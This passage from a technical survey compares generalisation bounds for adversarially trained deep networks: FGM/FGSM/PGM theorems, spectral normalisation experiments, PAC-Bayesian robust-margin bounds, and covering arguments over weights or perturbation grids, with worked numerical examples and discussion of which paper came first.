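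They note that when q is below 1, the sum stays below 1/(1 − q), so extra steps increase the bound by at most a fixed factor. This looks too favourable. If the gradients of two networks point in slightly different directions everywhere, each step adds to the distance between the attacked inputs, and r steps can move them r times as far apart as one step does. But for small q, the printed sum stays near 1 regardless of the number of steps.

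The WRM theorem does not need κ because its formula for the perturbation never divides by the length of the gradient. At the maximum of the penalised objective, the perturbation is 1/λ times the gradient of J at the attacked input. Comparing two networks then gives a factor of 1/(λ − Q) instead of ε/κ, and the theorem requires Q to be smaller than λ. This is also a strong condition. Farnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings amount to a λ of about 0.1, so a five-layer network whose layers all have the same spectral norm satisfies the condition only if that norm is below about 0.6.

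### Spectral normalisation in practice

Every version of the bound shrinks when the spectral norms do, so Farnia and colleagues proposed limiting them during training. After every update, they divide each weight matrix by max(1, s/β), where s is its spectral norm and β is the chosen limit. For a convolutional layer, they estimate s by repeatedly applying the convolution and its transpose to a vector.

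An earlier method by Miyato and colleagues normalises only the convolution's kernel, the small array of weights that slides over the image, and does not account for the kernel using each pixel several times. With a nominal limit of 1.6, the two convolutional layers of AlexNet ended up with spectral norms of 7.7 and 7.5. Accuracy on held-out images under PGM was 55%, compared with 60% when both norms were actually 1.6.

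The table gives some of the results, as percentages of images the network classified correctly under the attack used in training. "Limited" means with spectral normalisation.

| Data and network | Attack | Training | Test | Training, limited | Test, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | none | 100 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | FGM, ℓ2 | 98 | 54 | 93 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
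| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGM, ℓ∞ | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | WRM | 100 | 61 | 76 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGM, ℓ2 | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | FGM, ℓ2 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 96 |

Spectral normalisation did not lower test accuracy in any of the 42 combinations of data, network and training method. This is partly because Farnia and colleagues chose β on held-out images and could leave the norms unlimited. For AlexNet, part of the narrower gap between training and test accuracy comes from a worse fit to the training data. For ResNet, training accuracy stayed at about 100% while test accuracy rose by six points, so a worse fit does not explain the improvement. On MNIST, the gap grew from zero to four points while test accuracy improved, because the network with limited norms was much easier to train.

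Spectral normalisation helped AlexNet more than the other regularisers did. Under PGM attack, accuracy on held-out images was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation also made random labels harder to fit. Without it, AlexNet could fit random labels on attacked images only slightly more slowly than in ordinary training.

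These experiments support limiting spectral norms, but they do not test the factor 1 + εQ/κ. The bound for unperturbed data contains the same product of norms, so it gives the same reason to limit them. The theorems do not cover ReLUs, which the standard AlexNet and the ResNet used, although the ELU version of AlexNet behaved similarly.

### The sign step and low-rank weights

*Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (Gao and Wang, 2021) returns to Rademacher complexity and studies FGSM. The inequality for the Euclidean step does not hold for FGSM because the sign function is discontinuous. If the gradient g changes from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01), its length stays at about 1, but the FGSM perturbation of the second coordinate changes from ε to −ε.

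Xiao and colleagues give Gao and Wang's condition as |∇J| ≥ κ for all inputs in the domain. For a sign step, this has to hold in every coordinate, which excludes the values around zero, where the sign function jumps. Any two remaining values with opposite signs differ by at least 2κ, while their signs differ by 2, so the sign function is Lipschitz on the remaining values with constant 1/κ. As in the theorem for FGM, κ then appears in the denominator of the bound.

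The rest of Gao and Wang's bound depends on the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices. Gao's dissertation, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, explains the idea. A matrix of rank r passes on only r independent numbers, however wide the layer is. The layers above it therefore act as a function of r variables, and the product of their spectral norms limits how fast this function can change. The whole network is then a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of few variables. A bound for all such functions holds for any number of upper layers, so it does not depend on depth. It also depends less on width than earlier bounds.

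This approach is best suited to very low ranks. The logarithm of the covering number for Lipschitz functions of r variables grows like (1/ζ)^r, so at ζ = 0.1 it is about 100 for r = 2 and 10 billion for r = 10, ignoring constants. In experiments on synthetic data, Gao and Wang found that the complexity did not depend on depth when the weight matrices had low rank. They also proved that the complexity is always larger under FGSM than on unperturbed data, though normalising the weights can limit the difference.

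Trained networks rarely have weight matrices of exactly low rank. In *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) also analyze matrices of approximately low rank. Their networks process data with several channels, such as the bands of a multispectral image. Each layer applies a fixed orthogonal transform across the channels, then multiplies each transformed channel by its own matrix. Their adversarial bounds are smaller when these matrices have low rank. They also show that, under certain conditions, adversarial training pushes very large ReLU networks of this type towards low rank.

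Their general assumptions limit the length of the inputs, the norms of the weights and the shape of the loss, but do not include Gao and Wang's condition that sets a minimum for the gradient with respect to the input. Their networks also use ReLUs, whose gradients can be zero. Low rank can therefore be useful in a robust bound without κ.

### How small κ has to be

Training a network well forces κ to be small. Suppose the gradient of J has length at least κ everywhere within distance ε of x, as the FGM theorem requires. Starting from x, follow the gradient downhill for a distance ε. The path stays inside that region, and J falls by at least κε along it. The cross-entropy is never negative, so

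κ ≤ J(x)/ε.

This must hold for every example the network could be tested on, including the one it classifies with the most confidence. If the network assigns a probability of 99.9% to the correct class of some image, J is about 0.001 for that image. With ε = 2.44, κ is then at most 0.0004, and for the five-layer network with Q = 5 the factor 1 + εQ/κ is at least 30,000. Halving the lowest loss roughly doubles the factor.

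Farnia and colleagues checked the condition by plotting the gradient lengths of a spectrally normalised AlexNet at its training images, and they took the plot to suggest that the condition holds. However, the theorem needs a lower bound on the gradient length throughout a ball around every possible input, and measurements at the training images cannot establish this.

For two classes, part of the problem has a simple remedy. FGM uses only the direction of the gradient, and any decreasing loss of the margin yf(x) has a gradient in the same direction, up to sign, as that of the score f(x). One could therefore require a lower bound on the gradient of the score, which does not shrink as the cross-entropy falls. This gradient would still vanish at some inputs, such as local maxima of the score.

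The condition for FGSM is even stricter. It requires every coordinate of the gradient to have absolute value at least κ. If the gradient is also continuous, no coordinate can change sign on a connected set of inputs with the same label, because it would have to pass through zero. The attack therefore adds the same perturbation to every input in that set. Linear classifiers behave this way, but there is little reason to expect a deep network to do so over a large region.

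*On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) lists both papers among those with unrealistic assumptions. Xiao and colleagues point out that the bound goes to infinity as κ goes to 0. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1, and the theorem gives no information when κ is small.

### What a bound for one attack covers

FGM, FGSM and PGM always produce an input in B(x), so the single-attack loss is at most the robust loss. An upper bound on the single-attack loss on new data therefore does not bound the robust loss. In the example with a = −0.01, FGM gives a loss of 0.001, while another permitted input gives 0.499. A theorem for FGM covers only the loss of 0.001. Likewise, a theorem for 15 steps of PGM does not cover a 16th step or another step size. The WRM perturbation need not lie in B(x), so its loss may not be below the robust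 loss.

The results for AlexNet suggest how much the choice of attack matters. Before spectral normalisation, with ℓ∞ perturbations, the network trained and tested with FGSM had a test accuracy of 51%, 49 points below its training accuracy. The one trained and tested with PGM had a test accuracy of 44%, 55 points below its training accuracy. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, note that current evaluations use stronger attacks than these, such as AutoAttack.

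Even so, a bound of this kind applies to deep networks and, unlike the surrogate bounds, compares the same loss on training and test data. Both losses are easy to measure. The robust gaps in the experimental literature, including the 59 points for VGG-19, are also gaps under a particular attack, because nobody can compute the exact maximum for such networks. If a security analysis specifies one attack program with fixed settings, the theorem addresses exactly that threat. The bound is still likely to be large, because κ is probably tiny and a user has no practical way to verify it.

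### Adding noise under the robust margin

Xiao, Sun and Luo removed the gradient condition by returning to the exact minimum over B(x). Earlier PAC-Bayesian work had tried to control the change in the whole vector of scores,

f_{w+u}(A_{w+u}(x)) − f_w(A_w(x)),

where u is the noise added to the weights w. Both the weights and the attacked input differ between the two terms. Xiao, Sun and Luo doubt that any reasonable bound on this vector exists without additional assumptions, and they do not try to find one. They work with a single number instead, the smallest lead that class i can have over class j anywhere in B(x):

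RM(x, i, j) = min over x′ in B(x) of [score of class i at x′ − score of class j at x′].

The smallest margin of an example with label y is the smallest value of RM(x, y, j) over the other classes j, because the two minimisations can be done in either order. Controlling RM(x, y, j) for every pair of classes y and j therefore controls the smallest margin.

Their main lemma concerns any real-valued function g_w(x) that depends on the weights. Suppose that, for every input x,

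|g_w(x) − g_{w′}(x)| ≤ Σ_j A_j·‖x‖·‖W_j − W′_j‖.

Then the minimum of g over B(x) satisfies the same inequality with ‖x‖ + ε in place of ‖x‖.

The proof uses the same comparison as the covering bound of Awasthi and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer. The two minima differ by at most the difference between g_w and g_{w′} at one of the two worst inputs. This input serves as the intermediate adversarial example, and its length is at most ‖x‖ + ε, so the assumption applies there. The proof does not depend on the distance between the two worst inputs, so it needs neither a lower bound on the gradient nor a smooth activation.

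For a ReLU network on an unperturbed input, the noise changes the lead of one class over another by at most twice the earlier bound on the scores. The lemma turns this into

|RM_{w+u}(x, i, j) − RM_w(x, i, j)| ≤ 2e·(B + ε)·s₁⋯s_l·Σ_j ‖U_j‖/s_j.

Xiao, Sun and Luo also had to restate the PAC-Bayes step, which originally required the noise to change no score by more than γ/4. In their version, it is enough that with probability at least one half the noise changes every RM by less than γ/2. A network with noise of this size that makes a robust error at margin 0 still has one at margin γ/2, and any robust error of the noisy network at margin γ/2 is an error of the original network at margin γ. The rest of the proof for unperturbed data then goes through. For Euclidean attacks, the robust error on new data exceeds the robust training error at margin γ by at most a constant times

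√( ((B + ε)²·l²·m·log(lm)·Φ + log(ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ), with Φ = (s₁⋯s_l)²·Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F²/s_j².

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all weights at once, so Φ can be computed from the norms of the trained network instead of limits set in advance. The formula is the bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro for unperturbed data, with B replaced by B + ε. For images of length 49 and ε = 2.44, this raises the main term by 5%. The corresponding increase in the theorem for FGM was at least 13-fold for the small five-layer example.

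For other ℓp attacks, where B and ε are measured in the ℓp norm, the theorem multiplies B + ε by max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)). Under an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, this factor is √3072, or about 55. It comes mostly from converting the largest pixel value to Euclidean length. If images are measured directly by Euclidean length, an attack with ε = 8/255 adds at most ε√d, about 1.7, to a length that can be as large as 55.

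The lemma depends only on the lengths of the permitted inputs, so Xiao, Sun and Luo can cover other perturbation sets by replacing B + ε with the greatest length of any permitted input. They also treat a simple residual network, in which each layer adds its input to its output. The bound for this network contains s_j + 1 where the bound for an ordinary network has s_j.

Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds are purely mathematical artefacts. This is convincing for the robust loss, since their theorem has no such terms. The conclusion does not follow for the FGM loss, where the jump from 0.501 to 0.001 is real and the complexity can be 0.25 when the other two complexities are almost zero. Their theorem still bounds the FGM error on new data, because that error is at most the robust error. But the bound uses the robust training error, which can be much higher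 than the FGM training error and which gradient attacks can underestimate.

They also suggest that the larger robust gap probably comes from larger values of Φ/γ² after adversarial training. This is plausible, but the theorem cannot establish it because the bound is far too large to determine the actual gap. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, Xiao, Sun and Luo report norm-based bounds above 10⁹, while no gap can exceed 1. The theorem also bounds the robust gap but not ARC, because the proof adds noise to one trained network at a time and does not measure how well the class can fit random signs.

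## First direct bounds for deep networks: covering the weights or the perturbations

Bounding ARC by covering numbers requires approximating the robust losses of a whole class with a finite set. This means comparing any two networks under attack, even though their worst inputs generally differ. Xiao and colleagues compare both networks at a single permitted input, an intermediate adversarial example.

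### One input for two networks

Fix an example (x, y). Let h_f(x′) be the ordinary ramp loss of a network f at x′, and let h̃_f be its robust loss, the maximum of h_f over B(x). The lemma states that for any two networks f and g, some x° in B(x) satisfies

|h̃_f − h̃_g| ≤ |h_f(x°) − h_g(x°)|.

To prove it, suppose f has the larger robust loss and let x° be a worst input for f, so that h̃_f = h_f(x°). The robust loss of g is a maximum over B(x), so it is at least h_g(x°). Subtracting gives

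0 ≤ h̃_f − h̃_g ≤ h_f(x°) − h_g(x°).

If g has the larger robust loss, the same argument works with a worst input for g.

The choice between the two worst inputs matters. Suppose the adversary has only two options, where f has losses 0.9 and 0.5 and g has losses 0.5 and 0.6. The robust losses are 0.9 and 0.6, a difference of 0.3. The ordinary losses differ by 0.4 at the first option, the worst input for f, which is at least 0.3 as the lemma requires. They differ by only 0.1 at the second option, the worst input for g.

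The lemma slightly sharpens an elementary fact about any two functions, |max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|. Either works equally well for building covers. Awasthi and colleagues had already used the same comparison for networks with one hidden layer.

If g stays within ζ of f at every input the adversary can reach from the training set, their robust losses differ by at most ζ on every training example, wherever the worst inputs are. A finite set of networks that covers the ordinary losses at all reachable inputs therefore also covers the robust losses. The sparsification cover of Bartlett and colleagues does not cover the losses at all reachable inputs, because it approximates a weight matrix only through its effect on the n original inputs.

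In the simplest case, the earlier example of the functions x ↦ wx with |w| ≤ 2 and |x| ≤ 1, an attack only slightly increases the size of the cover. Without an attack, four weights cover the class to within ζ = 0.5. If the adversary can move x by 0.25, |x| can reach 1.25, so each weight in the class must lie within 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 of a grid weight. Five weights are enough for this: −1.6, −0.8, 0, 0.8 and 1.6.

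### From a grid of weights to a bound on ARC

For a deep network, Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices themselves. Take two classes first, and let the network have l layers, 1-Lipschitz activations that equal 0 at 0, and matrices W_j with Frobenius norm at most M_j. Let every reachable input have Euclidean length at most B + ε, as under a Euclidean attack, and write

D = (B + ε)·M₁⋯M_l.

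No network in the class can produce a score larger than D in absolute value.

Suppose we replace each W_j by a nearby matrix W′_j, with ‖W_j − W′_j‖ ≤ η_j, one layer at a time. The input to layer j has length at most (B + ε)·M₁⋯M_{j−1}, so the change alters the output of that layer by at most η_j times this length. The later layers can multiply the change by at most M_{j+1}⋯M_l. Adding up all l replacements, the score changes by at most

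D·Σ_j η_j/M_j

at any reachable input. The choice η_j = ζM_j/(lD) makes the total at most ζ. For ten layers and ζ equal to a tenth of D, each matrix may be off by 1% of its norm limit.

It remains to count the matrices in the cover. A ball of radius M in a space of k dimensions needs at most (3M/η)^k balls of radius η to cover it. The matrix W_j has h_j·h_{j−1} entries, where h_j is the width of layer j and h₀ is the input dimension d. If P = Σ_j h_j·h_{j−1} is the total number of weights, the choice of η_j above gives

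log N(ζ) ≤ P·log(3lD/ζ).

By the lemma, this also bounds the covering number of the smallest margins. *Bridging the Gap* states more generally that the log covering number of the robust class is at most the sum of the log covering numbers of the layers' weight spaces.

The last step is Dudley's integral, which applies because the class contains the zero network and no score exceeds D. Integrating the square root of P·log(3lD/ζ) from 0 to D gives at most 2D·√(P·log(3l)). The complexity of the smallest margins is therefore at most

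24·(B + ε)·M₁⋯M_l·√(P·log(3l))/√n.

If h is the largest of the widths, counting the input as a layer, P is at most l·h². This gives the bound in the form that Xiao and colleagues state, of order

(B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)·M₁⋯M_l/√n.

The bound depends only weakly on the attack. An ℓ∞ attack replaces B + ε with B + ε√d, a small increase for CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255. Xiao and colleagues also treat classes in which M_j limits the largest ℓ1 norm of any row. Inputs can then be measured by their largest coordinate, and the same ℓ∞ attack raises the limit on that coordinate only from 1 to 1.03.

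### The price of counting weights

The factor h comes entirely from the exponent in the ball-covering estimate. The logarithm of the cover's size is proportional to the number of weights, and Dudley's integral takes the square root of that logarithm. An h × h matrix has h² weights, so it contributes √(h²) = h.

The factor depends on the number of free parameters rather than the number of matrix entries. *Bridging the Gap* notes that it falls to about √(rh) if every matrix has rank r, since roughly 2rh numbers determine such a matrix. With h = 512 and r = 10, the square root of the count is about 101 instead of 512. The same reduction applies to convolutional layers. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. The full matrix for this layer on 32 × 32 images has over four billion entries, but almost all of them are zeros or repeats. Only the 36,864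 weights have to be covered, so the layer contributes √36,864 = 192 rather than 65,536.

The earlier network has nine copies of the 512 × 512 matrix and a final row of length 1, so P is about 2.4 million and 24·√(P·log(3l)) is about 68,000. The corresponding factor in the improved peeling bound for unperturbed data is 4.7, and both factors multiply the same product of Frobenius norms. If the attack barely lengthens the inputs, the adversarial bound is therefore about 14,000 times the bound for unperturbed data.

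However, the proof also works if one covers a ball in the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm, and *Bridging the Gap* quotes the result with a product of spectral norms. For this network all the spectral norms are 1, so the bound becomes 68,000 in units of (B + ε)/√n. The ordinary covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues was about 3 × 10⁷ in the corresponding units. That bound has no explicit factor of the width h, but the ratio of the (2,1) norm to the spectral norm for each of these matrices is 512, which equals h. The counting bound therefore compares worst with peeling, or with covering when the (2,1) norms are small.

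With either norm, the bound is vacuous for networks of ordinary size. A useful γ cannot exceed the largest possible score D, so the complexity term in the generalisation theorem is at least 48·√(P·log(3l)/n). For ten layers, this falls below 1 only with almost 8,000 training examples per weight. The newer theorem applies at any depth, but for one hidden layer the older covering bound by Awasthi and colleagues is somewhat better. With d = 784, m = 100 and n = 60,000, the factor in front of the norms is 1,076 in the older bound and about 9,000 in the newer one.

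### Several classes

With K classes, the output is a vector of scores and the robust loss is no longer a function of one score. This does not affect the lemma, which compares losses at one input. A change in the scores of Euclidean length ζ moves the margin by at most 2ζ and the ramp loss by at most 2ζ/γ, so the same cover works with an extra factor of 2/γ. (At zero weights every loss equals 1 instead of 0, but subtracting 1 from every loss leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that an adversary can force an error on a new example is then at most

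(fraction of training examples with smallest margin ≤ γ) + 96·(B + ε)·M₁⋯M_l·√(P·log(3l))/(γ√n) + 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The number of classes, K, affects the bound only through the last matrix, which has K rows and adds K·h_{l−1} weights to P. In the linear case, sorting the examples by label instead gave a factor that could grow like K^(3/2). *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* attributes similar growth to an early version of Xiao and colleagues' paper, but the covering argument does not require it.

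### How far the lower bound is from the upper one

The earlier lower bound by Xiao and colleagues, of order (B + ε)·M/√n with M = M₁⋯M_l, lacks the factors h and √(l·log l). Its proof uses linear activations, but a simple example gives the same result with ReLUs. Let the sample consist of n copies of one input x of length B ≥ ε, all labeled +1, and consider only networks that pass a single number from layer to layer. If the first layer points along x, the smallest score over B(x) can be M(B − ε) when the last weight is positive and −M(B + ε) when it is negative.

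Because the examples are identical, only the sum v of the random signs matters. When v is positive, the supremum is at least v·M(B − ε), and when v is negative, it is at least |v|·M(B + ε). The two cases are equally likely, so the expected supremum is at least E|v|·M·B. Khintchine's inequality gives E|v| ≥ √(n/2), and B is at least half of B + ε, so the complexity of the smallest margins is at least 0.35·(B + ε)·M/√n.

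For the ten-layer network class, the upper bound is about 190,000 times this. If the activations are linear, the class consists of the linear classifiers whose weight vectors have length at most M, and the two-sided theorem bounds their complexity by M(B + ε/2)/√n. The counting bound is too large by a factor of at least 68,000 in that case, because the grid treats different weights as different functions. Doubling one matrix and halving the next changes the weights but not the function the network computes, and that function has only d parameters, whatever the depth of the linear network. ReLU networks also have many equivalent sets of weights, but they can compute far more functions, so we cannot infer from the linear case how loose the bound is for them.

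### A finite list of perturbations

The second route to a direct bound covers the perturbations instead of the weights. It began with adversaries who choose from a finite list. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) let the adversary replace each input with any of at most k alternatives, which need not be close to the original or even belong to the same space.

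Their learner plays a zero-sum game against the adversary. In each round, the adversary puts weights on the k alternatives of every training example, and the learner finds a classifier with the fewest errors on the weighted alternatives. The final prediction comes from a classifier drawn at random from all the rounds. Let V be the VC dimension of the class. To come within α of the best achievable robust error with probability at least 1 − δ, Attias and colleagues need a number of examples of order

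(k·log k·V + log(1/δ))/α².

An earlier bound by Feige, Mansour and Schapire grew like 1/α⁴ and applied only to finite classes. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that bound by 10,000 and the newer one by 100.

The factor k arises because the learner may mix classifiers, so the proof has to bound the Rademacher complexity of a maximum of k averages. For single classifiers from a class of VC dimension V, *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves a bound that grows only logarithmically with k. It shows that the robust loss class has VC dimension of order at most V·log(Vk). In the proof, m examples with k alternatives each give at most km points, which the classifiers can label in at most about (km)^V ways. These labels determine the robust losses, so the losses can take all 2^m patterns only if 2^m is at most about (km)^V. For V = 10, a precise version of the count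 limits m to about 150 when k is a thousand and about 260 when k is a million.

These results do not apply directly to the usual adversaries, which can choose from infinitely many perturbations. But the bounds grow only logarithmically with k, so k can be large enough for a very fine grid of perturbations.

### A grid on the perturbation set

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft turned this into a bound for deep networks in *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning*. They write a perturbed input as A(x, δ), where δ is a parameter from a set that the adversary controls. For the usual additive attack, A(x, δ) = x + δ.

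The proof first removes the maximum over the perturbation δ by treating the loss, for each network and example, as a function of δ. Because |max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|, a cover of these functions that is accurate for every δ gives a cover of the same size for the robust losses.

The second step replaces the set of perturbations with a finite grid. Suppose the loss changes by at most L times the change in δ. If every δ lies within ζ/(2L) of a grid point, moving δ to the nearest grid point changes the loss by at most ζ/2. It is then enough to cover the ordinary losses to within ζ/2 on an enlarged data set that pairs every training example with every grid point. For example, let δ be a single number between −0.1 and 0.1, with L = 5 and ζ = 0.2. The grid points −0.08, −0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.08 are enough, so the enlarged set has 5n members.

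Mustafa and colleagues use ℓ∞ covers, which limit the largest difference at any point. Earlier covers measured distance by the root mean square over the sample, which would not work here because two networks could agree at almost every point of the enlarged set and differ greatly at the few points the adversary would choose. ℓ∞ covers exist for ordinary linear functions and networks, and their size depends only weakly on the number of points. For linear functions with weights of length at most a and N inputs of length at most b, the logarithm of the covering number at scale ζ is at most about 36·a²b²/ζ² times log N.

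The grid from the example has 5^d points in d dimensions, or about 10^2147 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072. The enlarged data set exists only in the proof. The bound contains the square root of the natural logarithm of the number of points. This logarithm rises from 10.8 for the 50,000 original images to about 4,950, so its square root rises from 3.3 to about 70.

For a deep network under an ℓ∞ attack, let s_j be limits on the spectral norms and a_j limits on the (2,1) norms, with the longest row and the Frobenius norm in their place for the last layer. The complexity term of Mustafa and colleagues is, up to a constant,

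l·(B + ε√d)·s₁⋯s_l·√(Σ_j a_j²/s_j²)·T/(γ√n),

where T is log n times the square root of a logarithm that includes the size of the grid. The method is modular. If someone proves a better ℓ∞ cover for ordinary networks, or one for another kind of model, it yields a robust bound with no new argument about the attack.

### Many classes and attacks that do not add noise

The number of classes K appears only inside the logarithm. The proof treats the K scores at an input as K separate points, which multiplies the size of the enlarged data set by K. This factor is small compared with the 5^d grid points, even for thousands of classes. However, the bound assumes fixed norm limits. A last weight matrix with K rows of length 1 has Frobenius norm √K, so the bound can still depend on K through the norms.

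The grid is unnecessary for linear classifiers, because the worst perturbation has a formula. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the older linear bounds are better than theirs when K is below √d, as on CIFAR-10, where K is 10 and √d is about 55.

Their approach does better with attacks that have few parameters, such as a spatial attack that rotates or shears an image. This attack multiplies the coordinates of each pixel by a 2 × 2 matrix δ and computes the new pixel values by interpolation. Rotating an image by a small angle can change some pixels completely, so a small ℓ∞ ball around the image does not contain the result. But δ has only four entries, and a grid with five values for each has 625 points. For 50,000 images, this grid raises the square root of the logarithm in the bound from 3.3 to only about 4.2. The larger Lipschitz constant of this attack requires a finer grid, but this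 adds little because the logarithm of the number of grid points is only four times the logarithm of the number of values per entry, and the bound has no factor of √d.

The proof also assumes that the transformation increases an image's Euclidean norm by at most a factor of four. This is reasonable for rotations and mild shears, but some of the permitted matrices magnify the image. If a 32 × 32 image has a single bright pixel near the corner, a tenfold magnification can spread it over enough pixels to make the norm 6.7 times as large. Using the largest norm of any transformed image in the bound fixes this.

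Mustafa and colleagues describe this as the first bound for an attack other than additive noise, which is true only for infinite perturbation sets, since the finite lists of Attias and colleagues could contain any alternatives. The weight cover also handles rotations. It depends on the perturbation set only through the length of the longest permitted input, so it needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant for the attack.

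### The cost of the grid

Mustafa and colleagues point out that the bound contains √d twice under an ℓ∞ attack. One √d is in B + ε√d and disappears for Euclidean attacks. The other is in T and remains for any additive attack in d dimensions, because the logarithm of the grid size is proportional to d.

*Bridging the Gap* estimates a larger factor, √(l·d) or more. The grid spacing depends on how quickly the loss can change with the input, which depends on the product of the spectral norms. If these norms exceed 1 by a fixed factor, the logarithm of their product grows in proportion to l. In a network with 19 layers of spectral norm 2, the layers after the first contribute 18·log 2, about 12.5, to the logarithm for each coordinate, and n = 50,000 contributes another 10.8. With d = 3,072, these two contributions alone make the square root about 270. If all the spectral norms are at most 1, the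 factor √l does not arise this way, but √d still does.

Which bound is smaller depends on the network. The weight-cover bound contains √P, while the grid bound contains √d and a sum of norm ratios a_j/s_j. For a matrix like the 512 × 512 one, a_j/s_j equals the width, so the grid bound has both √d and a width factor, and the weight cover gives the smaller bound. The grid can give the smaller bound when the layers are wide but most of their weight lies in a few rows, which makes the ratios small.

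Mustafa and colleagues suggest that a better proof would take the network into account when measuring the perturbation set. If the first layer projects the input onto d′ dimensions, an additive attack can affect the network only through those d′ numbers, so one would expect a factor of √d′ instead of √d. Their method gives the smaller factor only if the perturbation set itself is low-dimensional.

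They also prove a bound that shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithms, when the robust training loss is zero. It requires replacing the ramp with a smoother loss that follows a cubic curve from 1 down to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. The bound is the training loss plus a term r, which is roughly the square of the earlier complexity term, plus a term proportional to the square root of the product of r and the training loss. When the training loss is zero, only r remains, and it falls like 1/n. Squaring the complexity term helps when it is well below 1 but makes the bound worse when it is above 1.

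### Who was first

Three groups describe their result as a first for deep networks. Wei and Ma made the earliest claim in October 2019, in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, where they announced "the first direct analysis of robust test error for deep networks". They replace the usual margin with an all-layer margin, which measures how much one must disturb the outputs of all the layers together to make the prediction wrong. They measure the disturbance at each layer relative to the length of that layer's input.

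For a network with no training errors, their basic bound on the ordinary error is of order

(C₁ + … + C_l)/√n · √(average of 1/m_i²),

up to logarithms and a smaller confidence term, where C_j measures the complexity of layer j and m_i is the all-layer margin of training example i. The complexities add up instead of multiplying, although the margins can be very small in a network that amplifies disturbances. The robust version uses the worst case in the neighbourhood of each training example. It needs almost no extra work, because Wei and Ma cover the all-layer margins at every input at once, and the elementary inequality for maxima applies to minima as well. The result bounds the robust error directly, but it does not bound ARC for the robust margin loss, which depends only on the final scores.

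Mustafa, Lei and Kloft presented what they claim are the first bounds for deep networks "applying to the adversarial loss directly, not a surrogate" at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022. Wei and Ma's result also fits that description.

Xiao and colleagues claim "the first bound on ARC for deep neural networks". They posted the paper in November 2022, four months after the conference, submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in April 2023 and published it there in June 2026. But Mustafa and colleagues cite a 2021 manuscript with the same title by the same four people. *Bridging the Gap*, which shares two authors with that manuscript, accordingly places the weight cover first and the perturbation grid second.

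Mustafa and colleagues were the first to formally publish a covering argument for the robust margin loss of deep networks, by almost four years. Xiao and colleagues' manuscript came earlier if its 2021 version already contained the theorem for deep networks, which a citation alone cannot establish. Wei and Ma's claim to the first direct analysis of robust error predates both.

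## Removing the dependence on width

The direct bounds on ARC for deep networks contain an explicit factor of about the width m or the square root of the input dimension d, while the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues for unperturbed data depends on both only logarithmically. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues set out to remove this difference with a bound on the true robust loss that grows with d and m only as log(dm). The main theorem is in a two-page abstract in the proceedings of the 2024 Conference on Learning Theory, and the proofs are in a longer version that the group put online in June 2024.

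Let each weight matrix W_j have spectral norm at most s_j and entrywise ℓ1 norm at most a_j, and let B̃ be the largest Euclidean length of any input that the adversary can reach from the training set. For the ramp loss and 1-Lipschitz activations that equal 0 at 0, the theorem limits the robust generalisation gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to the order of

(B̃/(γ√n)) · s₁⋯s_l · (Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2) + √(log(1/δ)/n),

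apart from logarithms. The perturbation sets can have any shape. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the complexity of standard and robust generalisation is "nearly identical".

### Counting functions instead of weights

The weight cover from the last section counts different weights separately even when they compute the same function, so counting functions instead might shrink it. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) quantifies the reduction.

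A ReLU network's function stays the same if we multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number, or if we reorder the units within a layer. Deng and colleagues proved that no other sufficiently regular transformation of the whole weight space preserves the function. For a network with S weights and offsets, H hidden units and G possible reorderings, using these two symmetries lowers the size of a cover with accuracy ζ from the order of ζ^(−S) to ζ^(−(S−H))/G. Their covers are accurate at every input, so they also apply to adversarial training.

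The saving is tiny for wide networks. The earlier network with nine 512 × 512 matrices and a final row has about 2.4 million weights and offsets but only 4,608 hidden units. At ζ = 0.1, S·log(1/ζ) is about 5.4 million, and the two savings together lower it by about 35,000, or less than 1%. Deng and colleagues also proved that the exponent S − H cannot be improved in general. At very fine accuracy, a cover that works at every input must therefore depend on the number of weights. A much smaller cover requires both coarser accuracy and stricter limits on the weights.

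### Maurey's sparsification lemma

The logarithm in the ordinary bound comes from an unpublished result of Bernard Maurey that Gilles Pisier wrote up in 1980. Suppose a vector U is a weighted average of vectors V₁, …, V_N, each of length at most 1. By Maurey's lemma, for any k, some unweighted average of k of these vectors, with repeats allowed, lies within 1/√k of U.

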